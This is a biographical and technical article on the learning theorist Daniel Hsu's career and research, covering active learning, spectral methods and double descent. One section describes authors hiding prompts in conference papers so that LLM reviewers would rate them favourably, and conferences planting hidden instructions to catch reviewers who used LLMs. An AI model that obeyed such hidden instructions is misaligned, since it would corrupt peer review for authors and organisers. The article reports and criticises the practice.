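# Daniel Hsu: career and research in machine learning theory

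## Career, honours and public statements

Daniel Hsu is a computer scientist at Columbia University who works on learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learning method needs to predict well. He is an associate professor of computer science and, since September 2025, associate director for research of Columbia's Data Science Institute. He wrote his doctoral thesis under Sanjoy Dasgupta on learning from few labelled examples, and later worked with Sham Kakade to develop methods for finding hidden structure in data. He and Mikhail Belkin studied why models that fit noisy data exactly can still predict well. He has also worked with Matus Telgarsky on what transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can compute, and with his Columbia colleagues Roxana Geambasu and Suman Jana on guarantees of privacy and robustness.

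### What learning theory asks

Suppose a clinic wants to diagnose a disease from a single blood reading. Everyone with a reading above a certain cutoff has the disease and nobody below it does, but the clinic does not know the cutoff. It needs a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to an input, in this case "ill" or "healthy" to a reading. The clinic has the readings and diagnoses of n past patients, randomly sampled from the population its future patients will come from. The obvious method is to set the cutoff at the lowest reading of any ill patient in the sample. This classifier makes no mistakes on the past patients, but it will make some on new ones. Its cutoff is a little above the true one, so it will label ill patients with readings between the two as healthy. The classifier's risk is its expected error on new patients.

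The risk exceeds 5% only if none of the n past patients fell in the 5% of the population just above the true cutoff, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. With 59 labelled examples, this probability drops below 5%, so the clinic can be 95% sure that the risk is no higher than 5%. Reaching a risk of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 examples. The number of examples a method needs to reach a given risk is called its sample complexity. In practice, some diagnoses may be wrong, or no cutoff may separate the ill from the healthy. Even the best cutoff then has a risk above zero, and the number of examples needed to come within ε of that risk can grow like 1/ε², compared with about 1/ε when neither problem arises.

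Generalization means that accuracy on the training data carries over to new data, which is not guaranteed. A classifier that memorized the exact readings of the ill patients in the sample and answered "healthy" to everything else would score perfectly on that sample but miss nearly every new ill patient. The textbook explanation for why a cutoff generalizes better is that it is a single number, so a cutoff that fits many patients is unlikely to fit them by luck. Hsu has worked with Belkin on models for which that explanation fails.

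Computation is another difficulty. With thousands of measurements per patient and no diagnoses, finding the model that best fits the data may take impractically long. In IEEE Intelligent Systems' *AI's 10 to Watch* (2016), a magazine feature on young researchers, Hsu called data and algorithms "mutually limiting". An algorithm can extract only the information the data contain, and data are useful only to the extent that an algorithm can extract that information. He added that most available data have no labels and will stay that way because labelling is expensive, a problem that nearly all his early work starts from.

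### Education and posts

Hsu graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2004 with a degree in computer science and engineering, according to his curriculum vitae. He then earned a master's degree in 2007 and a doctorate in June 2010, both at UC San Diego. His dissertation, *Algorithms for Active Learning*, is about learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled.

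He spent the following year as a postdoctoral researcher in statistics at Rutgers University in New Jersey, while also holding a visiting post in statistics at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Daniel Joseph Hsu*, a short biography from Columbia's Data Science Institute, he worked there with Kakade and the statistician Tong Zhang. The three had already published together in 2009. From June 2011 to July 2013 he was at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He gave talks at 19 universities, including Columbia, between February and April 2013, and joined Columbia's computer science department as an assistant professor that July.

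His promotion to associate professor took effect in January 2018. It did not include tenure, a permanent appointment that comes with this rank at many American universities, according to Columbia Computer Science's February 2018 notice, *Three faculty promoted to Associate Professor*. He received tenure in 2020. The Columbia Data Science Institute still listed him as an associate professor at the end of August 2026.

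The post he took up in September 2025 is administrative. In *Daniel Hsu on Shaping Collaborative Research at Columbia DSI*, an interview the Columbia Data Science Institute published in November 2025, Hsu said he would concentrate on two programmes, one that gives seed grants to new collaborations and one that appoints postdoctoral fellows. He has benefited from both. He also wants to help the institute's eight research centres with their programming and to see theoretical and applied research "equally well supported".

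### Honours

In 2009, Hsu received an honourable mention for an outstanding student paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. UC San Diego's computer science department gave him its dissertation award the following year. In 2014 he received Yahoo's Academic Career Enhancement Award, which supports junior faculty, and in 2016 a Sloan Research Fellowship, a research grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation for early-career scientists nominated by their peers. He became a Kavli Fellow in 2017, a title the US National Academy of Sciences gives to the young scientists it invites to its Frontiers of Science symposia. He spoke at the Japanese-American-German symposium in Bad Neuenahr that September.

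Hsu was named one of "AI's 10 to Watch" in the magazine's 2015 list, which appeared in the January/February 2016 issue. Columbia's pages mostly date the honour to 2015 and his curriculum vitae dates it to 2016, while Columbia Engineering's *Daniel Hsu* gives both years. The magazine's editor in chief, Daniel Zeng, introduces the selection as "the 2015 list". The magazine chooses ten people every two years. According to UC San Diego CSE's *Alumnus Daniel Hsu Among '10 to Watch' in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), candidates for this round had to have received their doctorates between January 2010 and December 2014, and Hsu met the earlier limit by six months. Members of the magazine's boards voted on a short list, and the full boards made the final choice. Hsu's page in the feature bases the case for him on his work in active learning and latent variable models, which explain observed data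 through unobserved quantities.

Hsu's most recent honour is the 2025 Google.org Scientific Progress Award, from Google's philanthropic arm. His homepage, *Daniel Hsu*, lists it among the grants and gifts that support his research, so it seems to be funding as much as a prize. His two current federal grants give a fair idea of his current interests. The Office of Naval Research is paying $534,617 from 2024 to 2027 for work on multi-group learning, which aims to predict well for many overlapping groups. The National Science Foundation is paying $475,000 from 2025 to 2028 for work on how features emerge in modern machine learning.

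### Conferences, institutes and students

In computer science, the leading conferences are as important as journals are in other fields, and their program chairs run the reviewing and make the final decisions on which papers to accept. Hsu has been a program chair three times. He co-chaired the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), the field's main meeting, with Alina Beygelzimer in 2019, and the smaller International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT) with Claire Vernade in 2024. In 2025 he was one of four program chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a far larger conference that covers all of machine learning. He also served from 2017 to 2020 on the board of the Association for Computational Learning, the organization responsible for COLT, and edits for four journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

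At Columbia, Hsu has spent a decade trying to bring statisticians, computer scientists and engineers together. In 2015 he and John Wright, an electrical engineer, started a seminar series on the theory behind data science. In 2017 they and several colleagues won $1.5 million from the National Science Foundation for a TRIPODS (Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science) institute, which ran seminars, tutorials and workshops connecting theory with practice. Hsu's curriculum vitae lists the grant as ending in August 2020, while the Data Science Institute gives 2022 as the end of the TRIPODS institute. An extension of the grant would explain the difference. In 2022 Hsu and the statistician Samory Kpotufe became co-chairs of the university's Foundations of Data Science Center.

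Outside Columbia, he helped organize *Modern Paradigms in Generalization*, a programme at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley that ran from August to December 2024. The institute invites researchers to spend a term together on one subject. This subject was timely because large neural networks predict well in circumstances where, according to the textbook explanation of generalization, they should not.

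By 2026, eight students had completed doctorates with Hsu and two more were working on theirs. Of the seven whose next jobs he lists, four went to technology companies, two went into finance (at Two Sigma and Citadel), and one, Rishabh Dudeja, stayed in academia, first at Harvard and then at Wisconsin. Hsu has also had three postdocs, all appointed through the Data Science Institute. Daniel Alabi went on to the University of Illinois, Debmalya Mandal to a Max Planck institute and then to Warwick, and Christopher Tosh to the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Several of these students and postdocs co-authored Hsu's best-known recent results. Clayton Sanford, who finished in 2024 and joined Google Research, wrote the transformer papers with him and Telgarsky, and Tosh worked with him on multi-group learning. Hsu has also supervised four high school students. His courses at Columbia range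 from computational linear algebra to the theoretical foundations of large language models.

### An applied project: dark energy

Hsu's publications include work on using online restaurant reviews to detect outbreaks of food poisoning and on determining crystal structures from scattering data. His longest-running applied project is in cosmology. It began with a seed grant from Columbia's Data Science Institute that paired him with the astronomer Zoltán Haiman. "I had no idea why this kind of collaboration would make sense," he recalled in the 2025 interview. His curriculum vitae lists the grant under 2014, but the institute dates it to 2015.

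Dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe. Nobody can observe it directly, but it affects how matter clumps together over time, which telescopes can detect indirectly. Light from a distant galaxy bends slightly as it passes a concentration of mass, including dark matter, which emits no light, so the galaxy's image is slightly distorted. Astronomers call this weak gravitational lensing. The distortion of any one galaxy is too faint to reveal much, but astronomers can use the pattern across a great many galaxies (more than a billion, according to the institute) to estimate how matter is distributed and how the universe has expanded.

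Machine learning is used in that last step. A common way to summarize a lensing map is to measure how strongly pairs of points at each distance correlate, which discards any structure that pairs do not capture. A neural network that takes in the whole map can use some of that structure. This is the subject of *Non-Gaussian Information from Weak Lensing Data via Deep Learning* (2018), whose first author, Arushi Gupta, was then Hsu's student. A 2020 paper examined what in the map such a network responds to. NASA's Astrophysics Theory Program funded the work for several years after the seed grant ran out.

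### Public statements on AI

Hsu has said little in public about AI beyond his own research, and he appears not to have made or signed any statement on AI risk or regulation. His list of talks includes one appearance before a regulator, at the US Federal Trade Commission's PrivacyCon in January 2016. In the November 2025 interview, he spoke as an administrator. He said the Data Science Institute is "well-positioned to help the university make sense of" AI's influence on people's lives, and has a chance to open new lines of research and bring the campus together while AI is having such an impact. In these remarks he described what Columbia should do but took no position on where the technology is heading.

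A section added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025, while Hsu was a program chair, classes hidden prompts in papers as scientific misconduct. Some authors had inserted text that a human reader would not notice but that a large language model would take as an instruction to review the paper favourably. The conference issued the section without any individual's name on it. ICML's *Organizers* lists Hsu as a program chair alongside Maryam Fazel, Simon Lacoste-Julien and Virginia Smith, with Aarti Singh as general chair.

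The statement treats a hidden prompt as misconduct even though ICML 2025 forbade reviewers to use language models to write reviews, so the prompt could only influence a reviewer who was already breaking the rules. It compares the prompt to a bribe. An author who offers one is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it, because the reviewer's wrongdoing does not excuse the attempt to subvert the review. This seems right, and if anything the comparison is kind to the authors, since a reviewer knows when someone is offering a bribe but may not know that a prompt is there. The statement accepts hidden prompts meant to detect the use of language models, which leaves room for an author to claim that this was the purpose. But detection requires only a harmless telltale phrase, not a request for a good score.

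ICML was much more lenient. The organizers learned of the practice only after they had decided which papers to accept. They then carried out what they described as a preliminary investigation and found "a handful of cases" among the accepted papers. They judged rejection too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably already arranged their travel, so they left the papers in the programme. They did contact the authors and report them to the conference's oversight committee and board. Because their reason was the timing, it offered no protection to anyone who tried the same thing the next year.

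Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the new program chairs for ICML 2026, warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a prompt injection in one paper could lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, they reported that the conference rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of all submissions, for a different reason. These papers were tied to reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to, and the conference caught those reviewers by hiding its own instructions in the submitted files.

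## Learning from few labels and finding hidden structure

Hsu studied two ways to learn when labels are scarce. As a doctoral student, he worked with Dasgupta on active learning, which aims to use few labels. He also worked with Kakade, Tong Zhang and later Animashree Anandkumar on latent variable models, which can be learned without labels.

### Choosing which examples to label

In the clinic example, if a perfect cutoff on the blood reading exists, reaching a risk of 1% takes on the order of 100 diagnoses of randomly chosen patients. Now suppose the clinic has readings from 100 patients but no diagnoses, and each diagnosis requires an expensive test. It can sort the patients by reading and test the one in the middle. If that patient is ill, so is everyone with a higher reading, and if healthy, so is everyone with a lower one. Either way, half the patients need no test. Repeating this step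 finds the cutoff after about 7 tests, because 2⁷ is 128. The gap widens as the target gets stricter, and Dasgupta points out in his survey *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs only about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

Binary search is unreliable when labels can be wrong. Number the patients from 1 to 100 by reading, and suppose that patients 31 to 100 are ill, but the test on patient 50 wrongly comes back healthy. The search then treats patients 1 to 50 as healthy and tests only patients 51 to 100 from then on. They are all ill, so the later results don't reveal the mistake, and the search puts the cutoff just above patient 50, misdiagnosing 20 people. A clinic that had tested all 100 patients would have seen one healthy result surrounded by ill ones and put the cutoff in the right place. In his dissertation, *Algorithms for Active Learning* (2010),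 Hsu warned that assuming a perfect classifier exists can be "a self-fulfilling delusion", since an algorithm that infers labels on this assumption never collects the evidence against it.

A popular shortcut has a similar flaw. It trains a classifier on a few random labels, then repeatedly requests the label of the example closest to the classifier's boundary. Dasgupta gives an example with four groups of points on a line, where the two outer groups hold 90% of the data. The first random labels will probably all come from the outer groups. The boundary then falls in one of the small middle groups, every later request goes there, and the other middle group stays mislabelled. The risk stays at 5% no matter how many labels the learner requests, although the best cutoff has a risk of 2.5%.

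### The 2007 algorithm

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, found a way to keep much of the saving without assuming that any classifier is perfect ("agnostic" refers to the missing assumption). They started from a 1994 scheme by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and requests a new label only where those classifiers disagree. That scheme needs perfect labels, and the set of surviving classifiers is usually too large to store. The 2007 algorithm replaces the set with ordinary training runs. It takes unlabelled examples one at a time and keeps two lists, one of examples whose labels it has inferred and one of examples whose labels it has requested. For each new example it does the following:

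1. It trains two classifiers, one that must label the new example positive and one that must label it negative. Both must agree with every inferred label, and each makes as few mistakes as it can on the requested ones.
2. It compares the two classifiers' error rates on all the examples so far.
3. If one error rate is higher by more than a threshold Δ, the data have settled the matter. The example gets the better classifier's label and joins the inferred list.
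4. Otherwise the algorithm requests the label and adds the example to the requested list.

At the clinic, a patient with a very high reading needs no test. Any cutoff that classified this patient as healthy would also misclassify the many patients with lower readings who tested ill, so its error rate would be much worse. The clinic has to test a patient near the cutoff, because the best cutoff that classifies the patient as ill and the best one that classifies the patient as healthy have almost equal error rates. A single wrong test result changes a cutoff's error count by only one, which isn't enough to rule the cutoff out.

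It is not obvious that this is legitimate. The algorithm chose which labels to buy, so they are not a random sample, and a test might have contradicted some of the inferred ones. But both classifiers agree with every inferred label. If one of those labels is wrong, it distorts both error rates by the same amount and leaves the difference between them untouched, and the algorithm uses only the difference. Standard results about random samples therefore still apply, and Dasgupta and colleagues used them to set the threshold at

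Δ = β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋),

where e₊ and e₋ are the two error rates and β is roughly √(d log n / n) after n examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way (1 for cutoffs). When the error rates are close to zero, Δ shrinks like 1/n instead of the more usual 1/√n. That looks like a technicality, but the exponential saving in labels depends on it.

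### When the saving disappears

How many labels the algorithm needs depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ, which Steve Hanneke had introduced to analyse an earlier method. Take all the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the population. Then find the share of the population on which at least one of them differs from the best, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes:

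θ = sup over r of Pr[some classifier within r of the best one disagrees with it on x] / r.

For cutoffs, the classifiers within r of the best one are those separated from it by at most a share r of the population, above or below. Together they disagree with it on a share of 2r, so θ is 2. A small θ means the region where labels are still needed shrinks in step with the risk. The 2007 paper defines θ using only values of r of at least ν + ε, where ν is the risk of the best available classifier and ε is the extra risk the user will accept.

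Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most about

θd(log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

labels, while passive learning needs about d/ε + dν/ε². When ν is zero and θ is small, the saving is exponential. When the best classifier has a risk of 10% and the user accepts 1% more, ν²/ε² is 100 and ν/ε² is 1,000, so active learning saves at most a factor of about ten, before allowing for θ. Asking for greater accuracy does not improve that factor. Nor would a cleverer algorithm do much better in general, because Matti Kääriäinen had already proved that some data force every active learner to request on the order of (ν/ε)² labels.

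The saving can also disappear when labels are perfect. Suppose patients are ill only if their reading falls between two limits, and only one patient in a thousand is ill. The clinic must test about a thousand people to find one who is ill before it can search for the two limits. Here θ is 1,000, and it grows without bound as the disease gets rarer. But Dasgupta and colleagues proved that their algorithm never needs many more labels than passive learning, so a user loses little by trying it on an unsuitable problem.

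In their simulations, the algorithm requested 2,141 of 10,000 labels to learn an interval covering a fifth of a line. Realistic problems are harder, because the known formulas for Δ often give values that are far too large, which leads to many unnecessary requests. To see what better formulas might achieve, Dasgupta ran the method on a ten-dimensional problem with the smallest Δ that would not exclude the best classifier, which can be calculated only if the best classifier is already known. With 50 labels, the method reached a risk that took passive learning about 500. But even with this ideal Δ, it had no advantage until the risk fell to about 8%, and the best possible risk was 5%.

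Part of the reason is that it accepts any example whose label is in doubt, even though some of these examples would rule out far more classifiers than others. Dasgupta's earlier strategy was more selective but takes too much computation to use, and Hsu left open whether anyone could make it practical. Researchers still use the disagreement coefficient. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound on it for decision trees, and *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses it to identify problems where unlabelled data are especially useful.

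### Importance weighting

In the 2007 algorithm, later classifiers must agree with every label already inferred. If the training routine is only approximate, as most are, one wrong inference can permanently exclude the best classifier. The labelled data are also a biased sample, so reusing them to train a different kind of model is unsafe. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), by Beygelzimer, Hsu, John Langford and Zhang, dealt with both problems by making the choice of which labels to request partly random.

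For each new example, their algorithm finds the best classifier so far and the best one that gives this example the opposite label. If their error rates are close, it requests the label. If the gap is clear, it requests the label only with probability p, which falls as the gap widens. Each label it obtains counts 1/p times, so a label requested with probability one in ten counts ten times, which makes up for the similar examples that the algorithm skipped. The weighted error rate of any classifier is therefore correct on average, even for a type of classifier that the algorithm never considered. Since p is never zero, the algorithm never permanently rules out a classifier, and training has to satisfy at most one constraint at a time instead of thousands.

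The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. With perfect labels and n examples, the bound on the number of label requests grows roughly as √n, compared with log² n for the 2007 method. Hsu seems to have thought this trade-off worthwhile. The second half of his dissertation, *Algorithms for active learning*, is about such methods, and he warns in the abstract that strict versions of the earlier approach "can be risky to deploy in practice".

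### Hidden Markov models from pairs and triples

A latent variable model includes variables that cannot be observed. One example is the hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between hidden states, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. Speech recognition long relied on such models, with units of sound as the hidden states and the recorded signal as the observations.

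The usual way to fit these models is expectation maximization (EM), called Baum–Welch when applied to hidden Markov models. EM starts with a guess at the model's parameters, uses it to estimate the hidden states, uses those estimates to improve the parameters, and repeats. No round makes the fit worse, but EM can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Suppose the data form three distant clusters, and EM starts with two of its three components in one cluster and the third between the other two. It can settle with two components sharing a cluster and one stretched over two clusters. Practitioners try many starting points and hope that one works.

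Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, which appeared at a conference in 2009, did away with the initial guess. Their algorithm needs only the frequencies of single observations, pairs and triples at the start of each sequence. Suppose there are m hidden states and n possible observations. The pair frequencies form an n × n table, P₂₁. Consecutive observations are related only through the hidden states, so this table has the form

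P₂₁ = O T diag(π) Oᵀ,

where O contains each state's observation probabilities, T the probabilities of moving between states, and π the starting probabilities. However large the vocabulary, the table therefore has only m independent columns. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix computation that cannot get stuck as EM does, finds the m directions they span. Call the matrix of these directions U.

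The triple frequencies then give a small m × m matrix for each observation x,

Bₓ = (UᵀP₃ₓ₁)(UᵀP₂₁)⁺ = (UᵀO) Aₓ (UᵀO)⁻¹,

where ⁺ is a generalized inverse, P₃ₓ₁ is the table of triples with x in the middle, and Aₓ combines the probability of producing x with that of moving to each next state. The algorithm cannot calculate Aₓ or UᵀO separately, but it does not have to. The probability of a sequence is a product of these matrices, one per observation, and inside the product each (UᵀO)⁻¹ cancels the UᵀO next to it. The algorithm can therefore predict sequences without ever working out O or T.

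This works if every state has a positive starting probability and both O and T have rank m. The condition on O means that no state's observation probabilities are a blend of the other states'. For example, if a third state's word probabilities were the average of the first two states', the algorithm could confuse it with an equal mix of those two. The states may still overlap heavily, so a single observation need not reveal which state produced it. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because Sebastiaan Terwijn showed in 2002 that learning hidden Markov models in general is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. The rank condition excludes the contrived models that his proof relies on.

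A model that only just meets the condition needs a great deal of data. The bound on the number of sequences grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the pair table, so halving σ can mean 16 times as much data. The size of the vocabulary matters less than the number of common words, which made the method attractive for language. But the method can return probabilities below zero or above one, and its errors can build up over a long series. Ma and Rodu (2023), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, reduced this error by forcing the predictions back to valid probabilities. They also write that Baum–Welch is still the most widely accepted method.

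### Recovering the hidden parts with tensors

The spectral algorithm predicts observations but does not recover the hidden parts of a model, such as the words that each topic favours. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge, Hsu, Kakade and Telgarsky, 2012) presents a method that recovers them for a family that includes topic models, hidden Markov models and mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. It uses the method of moments, which estimates a model by matching averages of products of observed variables to their theoretical values.

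In the simplest case each document has one topic. Topic i has probability wᵢ and a list of word probabilities μᵢ, and the words in a document are independent once the topic is fixed. The probabilities of pairs and triples of words are then

M₂ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ and M₃ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ⊗μᵢ,

where ⊗ forms the table of all products of entries. M₃ is a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Pairs alone are not enough, because different sets of topics can produce the same M₂.

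The first step, whitening, uses M₂ to find coordinates in which it becomes the identity matrix. In these coordinates the topics, suitably rescaled, are perpendicular unit vectors vᵢ. Any full set of such vectors would give the identity matrix, so M₂ alone does not determine which set is right. The third moment, which equals Σ (1/√wᵢ) vᵢ⊗vᵢ⊗vᵢ in the new coordinates, does determine it.

The next step is power iteration, which starts with any vector of length one, multiplies the tensor by it twice, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round squares the vector's coefficient along every vᵢ and multiplies it by 1/√wᵢ. Suppose there are two equally likely topics and the starting vector has coefficients 0.8 and 0.6. The factor 1/√wᵢ is the same for both, so each round squares the ratio of the smaller coefficient to the larger. The ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.56, 0.32 and 0.10, and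 after two more rounds it is 0.0001 and the vector is almost exactly v₁. The same procedure on a matrix would multiply both coefficients by the same number, so the ratio would stay at 0.75.

The tensor stretches v₁ by a factor of 1/√w₁, here √2, so the topic's probability w₁ is ½. Undoing the whitening gives the topic's word probabilities. The algorithm then subtracts this topic from the tensor and looks for the next. If the coefficients had started at 0.6 and 0.8, it would have found the other topic first. Exactly equal coefficients would stay equal, but the slightest disturbance would send the algorithm to one topic or the other. With exact moments, almost every starting point therefore leads to a true topic, which EM does not guarantee.

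The guarantee requires that no topic's word probabilities be a linear combination of the others', so there cannot be more topics than words. With real data, the moments are only estimates. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that a version of the method with random restarts tolerates small errors, and that the errors do not accumulate as it subtracts one topic after another. But estimating the moments accurately enough can take a lot of data. In the topic model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the amount of data that spectral methods need grows with the square of the number of topics, while the amount needed by the best possible learner, and by trained transformers, grows only linearly.

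The assumed model may also be wrong. Real documents mix topics, and their words are not independent. A version of the method allows for mixed topics, but if the data do not fit the model, the tensor may have no decomposition of the required form. In the researchers' experience with topic models, results could still be reasonable after a dozen or so iterations, though they expected robustness to matter more in other applications. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) attributes the guarantee of finding the best solution to the simple form of the models, in which the features are fixed in advance, rather than to the algorithm. If so, one should not expect the guarantee to carry over to neural networks, which learn their own features.

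Researchers still use these methods, mostly in supporting roles. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* (2025) uses a tensor decomposition to find a good starting point, which EM then refines. This helps with EM's main weakness, its dependence on where it starts. *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026) uses the spectral approach to estimate a hidden Markov model inside a larger algorithm. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes spectral predictors among its benchmarks for studying how language models predict such sequences.

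### Contextual bandits

Hsu worked with Langford again on contextual bandit problems, in which a learner observes the reward only for the action it chooses. For example, a news site uses information about each visitor, called the context, to choose one of K articles to show, then records whether the visitor clicks. The goal is to do nearly as well as the best of N policies, or rules for picking an article, and the shortfall is called regret. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, gave an algorithm whose regret after T visitors is on the order of √(KT log N), the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It relies on an optimization routine that finds the best policy for a given set of data, and it calls that routine only about √(KT/log N) times. The earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee needed about T⁵ calls, and its own authors nicknamed their paper the "monster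 paper". With ten articles, a million visitors and a million policies, that is roughly 850 calls instead of 10³⁰, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The new algorithm updates its mix of policies only occasionally and, like the 2010 active learning method, divides each observed reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) later cut the computation further by assuming realizability, which means that the learner's class of models contains the true relation between contexts, actions and rewards.

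## Why models that fit noise can predict well, and what transformers can compute

The guarantees for the spectral and tensor methods may not extend to neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. Since 2018 Hsu has worked on the theory of such large models, first with Belkin and later with Telgarsky and Sanford on transformers.

### The trade-off and the puzzle

Suppose a clinic fits a curve that predicts blood pressure from age. A straight line may be too rigid to follow the true relationship, and statisticians call the resulting error bias. A very flexible curve bends to follow the quirks of the patients in the sample, so a new sample would give a quite different curve. This instability is called variance. For squared error,

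risk = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part that no predictor can remove. Larger models have less bias but more variance, so the risk should trace a U as the model grows, with the best model somewhere in the middle. On this view, a model with no training error at all has gone too far.

Yet practitioners routinely train neural networks to fit every example, which is called interpolation, and the networks still predict well, even when some of the labels are wrong. The usual theory has trouble explaining this because it works by showing that training error and risk are close. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, every classifier has a risk of at least 10%, but an interpolating one has a training error of zero, so the gap remains however much data there is.

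### Rules that fit every noisy label

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, avoided the problem by directly analysing the risk of rules simple enough to allow it. The oldest interpolating rule gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. With 10% of labels wrong, its risk approaches 18%, because it errs whenever either the neighbour's label or the new point's label is wrong, but not both. In general, its risk can be up to twice the best possible.

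Simplicial interpolation does better than the nearest neighbour rule. It joins the training points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and predicts a weighted average of the labels at the corners. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has the wrong label, the nearest neighbour rule is wrong on a third of the triangle, but simplicial interpolation is wrong only on the quarter where that corner has more than half the weight. In ten dimensions, the nearest neighbour rule is wrong on about a tenth of the shape and simplicial interpolation on 1/1,024. Belkin and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data spread evenly over a suitable region, simplicial interpolation's excess squared error is at most 2/(d + 2) of the noise variance, where d is the number of dimensions. This bound is half the noise variance when d is 2 and 2% of it when d is 98.

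Their other rule reaches the best possible risk in any dimension. It averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to a neighbour shrinks to zero. At a training point, that point's own label outweighs all the others, so the rule reproduces it, including any noise. A short distance away, the other neighbours' labels together outweigh it. A wrong label therefore spoils predictions only in a tiny region, and Belkin and colleagues suggest that such regions are one source of adversarial examples.

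Devroye and colleagues had already shown that the risk of one such rule converges to the best possible risk, but not how fast. The 2018 rule's excess squared error shrinks like n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, α measures how smooth the true relationship is, and d is the number of input dimensions. No method can improve on this rate for all relationships of that smoothness, but it is still slow. In ten dimensions with α = 1, halving the excess error takes 64 times as much data. The paper proves that a rule can fit noise and still predict very well, but not that neural networks succeed for the same reason.

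### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018; journal version 2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues examined how risk changes as a model grows past the point of exact fit. They used samples from five standard datasets: three of images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), one of speech (TIMIT) and one of newsgroup posts. Their simplest model, random Fourier features, is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and never trained, so fitting it amounts to linear regression on N random features. When many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares.

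On 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the risk first followed the classical U-shaped curve as the number of features, N, grew. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model first had enough features to fit every example and the classifier was useless. With more features, the risk fell again, below the lowest point of the U. Hsu and his coauthors called this shape double descent. For a fully trained two-layer network on 4,000 digits, the risk peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, because each example has ten outputs to fit, one per digit. The same shape appeared in random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees.

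Their explanation is that at the peak the model has only just enough freedom to fit the data, so it has to bend sharply to pass through the noise. With more features there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm tends to be smoother. In one illustration, models with 40 and 4,000 features both fitted the same ten points exactly, but the norm fell from 695 to 159. For random features, the fitting method selects the small-norm fit by design. For trained networks, the explanation depends on a conjecture that gradient descent, the standard training method, also tends to find fits with small norms. The paper's supporting theorem covers only data without noise.

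According to the paper, some large networks may not be past the peak. ImageNet has about a million images in a thousand categories, so by the same count a network might need a billion parameters to fit it exactly. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller, and the paper recommends using the classical curve for those.

### An exact formula

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, found a case simple enough to calculate. The response is a linear combination of D independent Gaussian features plus noise of variance σ². The learner has n examples and uses p of the features, chosen at random. It fits them by least squares, taking the smallest-norm solution when p exceeds n. Write B for the sum of the squared true coefficients. For p ≤ n − 2,

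risk = [(1 − p/D)B + σ²] × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

and for p ≥ n + 2,

risk = (p/D)B(1 − n/p) + [(1 − p/D)B + σ²] × (p − 1)/(p − n − 1).

In between, the risk is infinite. The square bracket contains the signal in the unused features plus the noise, since the learner cannot tell them apart. The fraction after it is the factor by which fitting amplifies them. Near p = n, the data barely determine the coefficients, so small errors in the responses produce very large errors in the fit. The extra term for large p arises because n examples can determine only n of the p directions, and the smallest-norm solution is zero in the rest.

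With the paper's values of n = 40, D = 100, B = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the formula gives:

| Features used (p) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The first descent is missing here because the best small model uses no features. The best model overall uses all 100, even though it exactly fits the noise in all 40 examples. Using all the features is best only when the signal is strong enough. With σ² = 1, it gives a risk of 2.28, worse than the 2.00 from using none.

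The case for very large models also depends on not knowing which features matter. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and the learner adds features in order of importance, using 14 of them gives a risk of 0.12, compared with 0.67 for all 100. The case is therefore strongest when many features are useful but nobody can identify them.

### Objections to double descent

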